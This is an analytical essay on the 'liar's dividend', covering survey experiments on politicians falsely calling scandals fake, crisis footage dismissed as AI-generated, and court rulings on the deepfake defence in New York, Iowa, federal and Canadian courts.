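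Only the driver benefits from the liar's dividend, although the other two make his lie more likely to work. The woman's source file would expose his lie and might well persuade the neighbour. It probably wouldn't persuade the third person, who also distrusts the people vouching for it.

Sincere doubt is a particular problem for genuine crisis footage. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which distortions in a video, including those typical of deepfakes, could lower its credibility. Video filmed by someone running from gunfire has plenty of distortion even when no AI was involved.

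### Experiments on false claims of fakery

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a story fake. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they surveyed 15,287 American adults in five online studies. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing.

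In the two studies that compared text with video, some participants read a transcript of the remarks and others watched the clip. They then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, that called the story false. One version of the statement played on uncertainty about what is true, and the other rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

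The table shows how much each statement raised support compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers varied. Political psychologists treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Scandal and study | Statement about uncertainty | Statement against opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
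| Video, 2022 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

Among participants who read text reports in 2021, about 44% opposed the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he called the report fake. Calling it fake also reduced opposition among people from the other party, though usually by less.

The weak results for video may mean that people think video is hard to fake. Schiff and colleagues also point to a difference in wording. The politician in the video condition had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, while the one in the text condition only had to deny a story. The 2022 exception has at least two possible explanations. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two studies, and the later study came soon after an election, when people may be more willing to defend their own side.

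All of these data predate tools that let anyone make a realistic video by typing a sentence, so the reassuring result for video is probably the one least likely to still hold. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) report a later experiment on genuine audiovisual evidence and conclude that a political actor may indeed succeed by dismissing it as fake. This result would be expected if people now find the excuse more plausible, but the two teams' experiments can't by themselves show that the passage of time caused the difference.

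It is less clear that calling something fake adds much to an ordinary denial. In the third of the five studies, with 2,996 participants, claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from denial itself, which has always helped politicians. Plain denials may also work better than they used to, now that people know about fakes, but the study had no earlier period to compare with.

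When the researchers asked participants directly whether the politician had made the remark, 44% believed it if the politician had stayed silent, and 35% or 36% did if the politician had claimed misinformation. The earlier studies, which asked vaguer questions, had found no clear effect. The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, so one lie doesn't seem to produce general distrust. The experiments did not test the effect of hearing such claims week after week, as people do in a war. In another of the researchers' experiments, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

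### Crisis footage that people called fake

Officials dismissed genuine images as fakes before AI made it easy. In 2017, when asked about police violence in Catalonia, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Schiff and colleagues give this as an example of the uncertainty tactic, because he never claimed that any particular picture was false. They also cite Gabon, where a video showed the president looking healthy and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

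*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines the war in Sudan, where relatively few deepfakes were circulating. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. They dismissed footage of him as AI-generated, or said it showed a twin or a humanoid robot. Prominent politicians also said he was dead, although detection tools did not support the claim that the footage was fake. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the news, and only 52.6% believed it was real.

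Many of the people who spread the story of Hemedti's death believed it, and most had no way to check it. Mohamed suggests that some saw the death as a punishment he deserved and others hoped it would end the war.

The second case was closer to a plain lie. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked recording of himself with two other men by saying that AI had made it. He added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased", a claim that the rumour about Hemedti made more plausible. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and found that 91.4% distrusted him and 1.9% believed him. Some commenters told him that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. Others pointed to the overlapping voices and a GPS device talking in the background, which they thought no AI could produce.

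This is only partly encouraging, because the most-liked comments aren't a fair sample of the public, and the argument about overlapping voices would be much weaker against current tools. Mohamed also studied reactions to a cloned recording of the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Most commenters distrusted that post too, but they mentioned AI in only about a tenth of the reasons they gave. More often they attacked the person who had posted it. People seem to have judged both recordings largely by what they already thought of the men involved, which happened to give the right answer about Ardol.

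In the United States, people claimed that a genuine video of Alex Pretti kicking a car was made with AI, and Swedish public television, SVT, received a request to check it. Some people who sympathised with him had a motive to reject the video because it was unwelcome to them. But anyone who had followed the fact-checks of his retouched portrait and the sharpened frame of his death also had an honest reason to be suspicious. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the disbelief came from sympathy and how much from honest suspicion.

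### How an altered copy helps a denial

A liar can use a true claim about an altered copy to discredit the genuine recording. The van's driver can point to the stranger's sharpened still and correctly say that AI invented the number plate, without having to show that the woman's video is fake. A detector may flag the still, a watermark may confirm that an AI tool processed it, and a fact-checker may already have rated it false. Many listeners will then assume that the video is fake too, since it shows the same street and the same van.

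The people who used the fake face Grok generated to argue that the FBI had arrested the wrong man made a similar unsupported inference. Readers could do the same if they took PolitiFact's "False" rating of the sharpened Pretti frame as a judgment on the shooting, since the rating covered only that picture.

Someone could also discredit a genuine image on purpose. Running it through an AI editor takes a minute, and the edited copy may carry the editor's watermark. If that copy spreads further than the original, the person can invite others to test it and claim the original is fake. This is a version of the reversal attack that Young and colleagues describe, and it requires no technical skill.

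A fact-check that names the altered details, as Thompson's did for the Pretti frame, gives the driver much less basis for dismissing the genuine video as fake than the verdict "this image is fake" does. That kind of fact-check is possible only if somebody kept the woman's video.

### Matter of M.S.

In court, the liar's dividend takes the form of the deepfake defence. New York's highest court split four to three over one version of it in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* on 17 February 2026, with Chief Judge Wilson (2026) writing for the majority.

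Erie County accused a mother of failing to protect her daughter, who was 14 in 2019, from sexual abuse by the mother's live-in boyfriend. Its only evidence of the abuse was three videos that FBI agents had found on the computer of a man in Syracuse whom they were investigating over child sexual abuse images. He told an agent that he had hacked into a home security camera and saved parts of the footage. He did not testify, and neither did the mother, the boyfriend or the children. The agent testified about finding the files, and a state investigator testified that the mother's living room matched the one in the videos. The mother had also identified her daughter and boyfriend in screenshots. The Family Court judge admitted the videos and found abuse.

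The majority reversed that decision because of *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 case about a shop robbery. In that case, the shop's owner gave police the surveillance tape within two weeks and an officer confirmed the layout of the shop, but the court still found the foundation inadequate. In M.S. the gap was about two and a half years, and the files were excerpts chosen by a man facing prosecution. The county never presented the FBI agent as an expert in authenticating video, and its lawyer asked him only whether he had noticed anything that suggested tampering.

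Wilson wrote that the likelihood of alteration was "beside the point", because the party offering a video has to show that it is reliable. But the majority also considered deepfakes, and reasoned that matching a room to a video has become weaker proof because most fakes start from real pictures of real places and change only part of them.

Judge Madeline Singas and Judge Shirley Troutman each wrote a dissent. Troutman objected that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the Family Court. The mother's lawyer had suggested that the videos might have been "heavily altered", and the detailed theory appeared only on appeal. Troutman feared that opponents of any video could now raise the possibility of alteration without evidence and leave the other side to disprove it with experts most child protection agencies can't afford.

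Singas wrote that the hacker would have had to invent convincing scenes with the right voices and include objects that police later found in the boyfriend's locked bedroom, which had no camera. The hacker would also have had to invent a remark about the girl getting a "shot" in a video dated shortly after her real vaccinations. Singas argued that no tool could have done this by 2022. The majority answered that deepfake software had been widely available since 2017.

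Both statements about the technology can be true, because swapping a face into existing footage is far easier than inventing whole scenes. The majority's point that fakes borrow real details explains the couch and the lamp, but it doesn't easily explain objects from a room the hacked camera couldn't see. The dissenters have a much better argument on whether the videos were genuine.

But the majority didn't decide that question, and the county's proof had obvious gaps. The record showed no attempt to get testimony or even an affidavit from the hacker, who had talked to the FBI without a cooperation agreement. Police had seized the boyfriend's computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them. The agent might have been able to authenticate the videos if someone had asked him the right questions. The decision therefore seems to rest mainly on ordinary failures of proof, and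 the majority left room for circumstantial evidence in other cases. Lower courts may still read the decision as Troutman does, since the majority never explained how much circumstantial evidence would be enough.

Under a Family Court order, the videos were destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked for permission to appeal, so nobody can examine them again.

### State v. Amyda and other courts

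The Iowa Supreme Court reached the opposite result on 9 October 2026 in *State v. Amyda*. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police could not find the device that had made the video or establish the file's history.

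The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain the recording. He also argued that the video was a copy, which shouldn't be admitted when AI can produce convincing fabrications. Iowa's rules generally accept duplicates unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. His lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but no sign that anyone had manipulated this video, so the court found no genuine question and upheld the conviction.

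The woman was asleep during the recorded events, so, like the investigator in M.S., she had not witnessed them. Her evidence also consisted of matching details, though she knew those details far better than a visiting officer could. The prosecution might have struggled under New York's approach. The most useful difference between the cases may be what each side did about the source. The Iowa police looked for the device but did not find it, whereas Erie County had the boyfriend's equipment and did not use it. A judge can reasonably be more lenient when evidence could not be found than when it was available and nobody used it.

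Federal judges disagree about this too. In July 2026, in *United States v. Belt*, the Eighth Circuit left in place a ruling that admitted home security footage with gaps of up to 22 minutes. The footage did not show a car running over the victim, or who was driving at that moment. Police had received it from someone connected to a potential suspect, and no witness explained the gaps or the software that had downloaded it. Two judges would have reheard the case. One judge argued in an opinion that advances in AI video call for stricter standards of foundation. But the questions raised in that opinion, about who operated the camera and whether anyone had deleted footage, come from a test for audio recordings that the court adopted in 1974. They would help catch a crude cut as well as a deepfake, and nobody has to allege AI to ask them.

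In *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), the litigator Emily Hazlett reports that the few Canadian deepfake cases have mostly been criminal ones in which a party claimed that credible evidence was fabricated, an argument known as the deepfake defence. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance leaves judges to test such claims under the existing rules.

Those rules favour admitting evidence. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, another litigator quoted by Mach, objects that many deepfakes would meet this test. A laptop can be working properly and still store a cloned voice. The presumption protects honest parties from baseless challenges, but it also protects forgers unless the judge looks at where the file came from before it reached the laptop.

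### Weighing the two errors

Courts will exclude some genuine recordings if a bare accusation of fakery is enough to require full proof of authenticity, but they will admit some convincing fakes if the accuser must present evidence first. Which rule is better depends partly on how common fakes are among disputed recordings.

Suppose parties dispute 1,000 recordings. Honest parties can fully prove 70% of the genuine ones, using a phone or a good witness, and nobody can prove a fake. Under a strict rule, a bare accusation of fakery is enough to require full proof. Under a rule closer to the draft federal Rule 901(c), the challenger must first produce evidence that the recording is fake. Challengers can do this for half of the fakes and for 5% of the genuine recordings, because those look odd.

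| | 20 fakes in 1,000 | 200 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings lost if an accusation is enough | 294 | 240 |
| Genuine recordings lost if evidence is needed | 15 | 12 |
| Fakes admitted if an accusation is enough | 0 | 0 |
| Fakes admitted if evidence is needed | 10 | 100 |

With 20 fakes, requiring evidence saves 279 genuine recordings but admits 10 fakes, so it saves about 28 genuine recordings for each fake admitted. The strict rule is then better only if admitting a fake does more than 28 times as much harm as losing a genuine recording. With 200 fakes, the ratio falls to about 2. These figures are invented, but federal judges reported few challenges, which suggests that the first column is closer to federal practice today. That may change, and family courts may already be different.

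The harm also depends on who loses the recording. Convicting an innocent person with a fake is usually thought worse than preventing a prosecutor from using a genuine video, which favours stricter proof from prosecutors. But in a child protection case, losing a genuine video may send a child back to an abuser. Defendants can also lose genuine recordings. Singas gives the example of a defendant with a video that establishes an alibi. If the prosecution can simply call it a deepfake, the defendant has to pay for an expert or give up the right not to testify. A rule that makes such accusations easy therefore helps whichever side wants the video kept out.

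The evidence-first rule still puts someone facing a convincing fake at a disadvantage. Judges could reduce this by ordering the other side to hand over the earliest file and the device before deciding whether the challenger has shown enough evidence. An innocent person often can't point to a flaw in a compressed copy, but an examiner may find one in the original. The other side may also fail to produce an original and have no good explanation.

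### Keeping unsupported claims from a jury

Even after a video is admitted, the defence can still tell jurors that it might be fake. Judges can deal with much of this before the trial, without the jury present, by asking the challenger which part of the recording is false and what supports that. The claim that a video "could be a deepfake" becomes less plausible when someone has to explain how the forger knew about a vaccination, one of the details in Singas's list. It would be unfair, though, to ask an innocent defendant who made the fake and how, since he may not know.

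A judge can stop a lawyer from claiming that an image is fake if nothing supports the claim. According to the note to draft Rule 901(c), which Singas quotes, courts have inherent authority over an argument "made without foundation in the evidence". Capra has written that a contention such as "it might be a deepfake" has to be "a nonevent". In *United States v. Schram* (2025), a defendant speculated that the children in illegal images might be computer-generated, and an appeals court held that the government did not have to produce evidence against a speculative assertion.

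Judges should use this power narrowly in criminal trials. A defendant who swears that he was somewhere else has offered evidence, even if it is weak, and his lawyer should be free to argue from it. The lawyer should also be able to point to a missing phone, an unexplained gap or a witness who never appeared, because those facts concern the particular recording, unlike a news story about someone else's deepfake.

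Banning the word "deepfake" might achieve less than judges hope. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a plain denial worked nearly as well as a claim of misinformation, although the participants were answering a survey about a politician, not weighing evidence as sworn jurors. Jurors may also bring their own suspicions. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that the adults they tested tended to dismiss genuine video even when no lawyer encouraged them to. A prosecutor with a genuine recording therefore has good reason to show the jury the phone and the original file, even in a state that requires neither.
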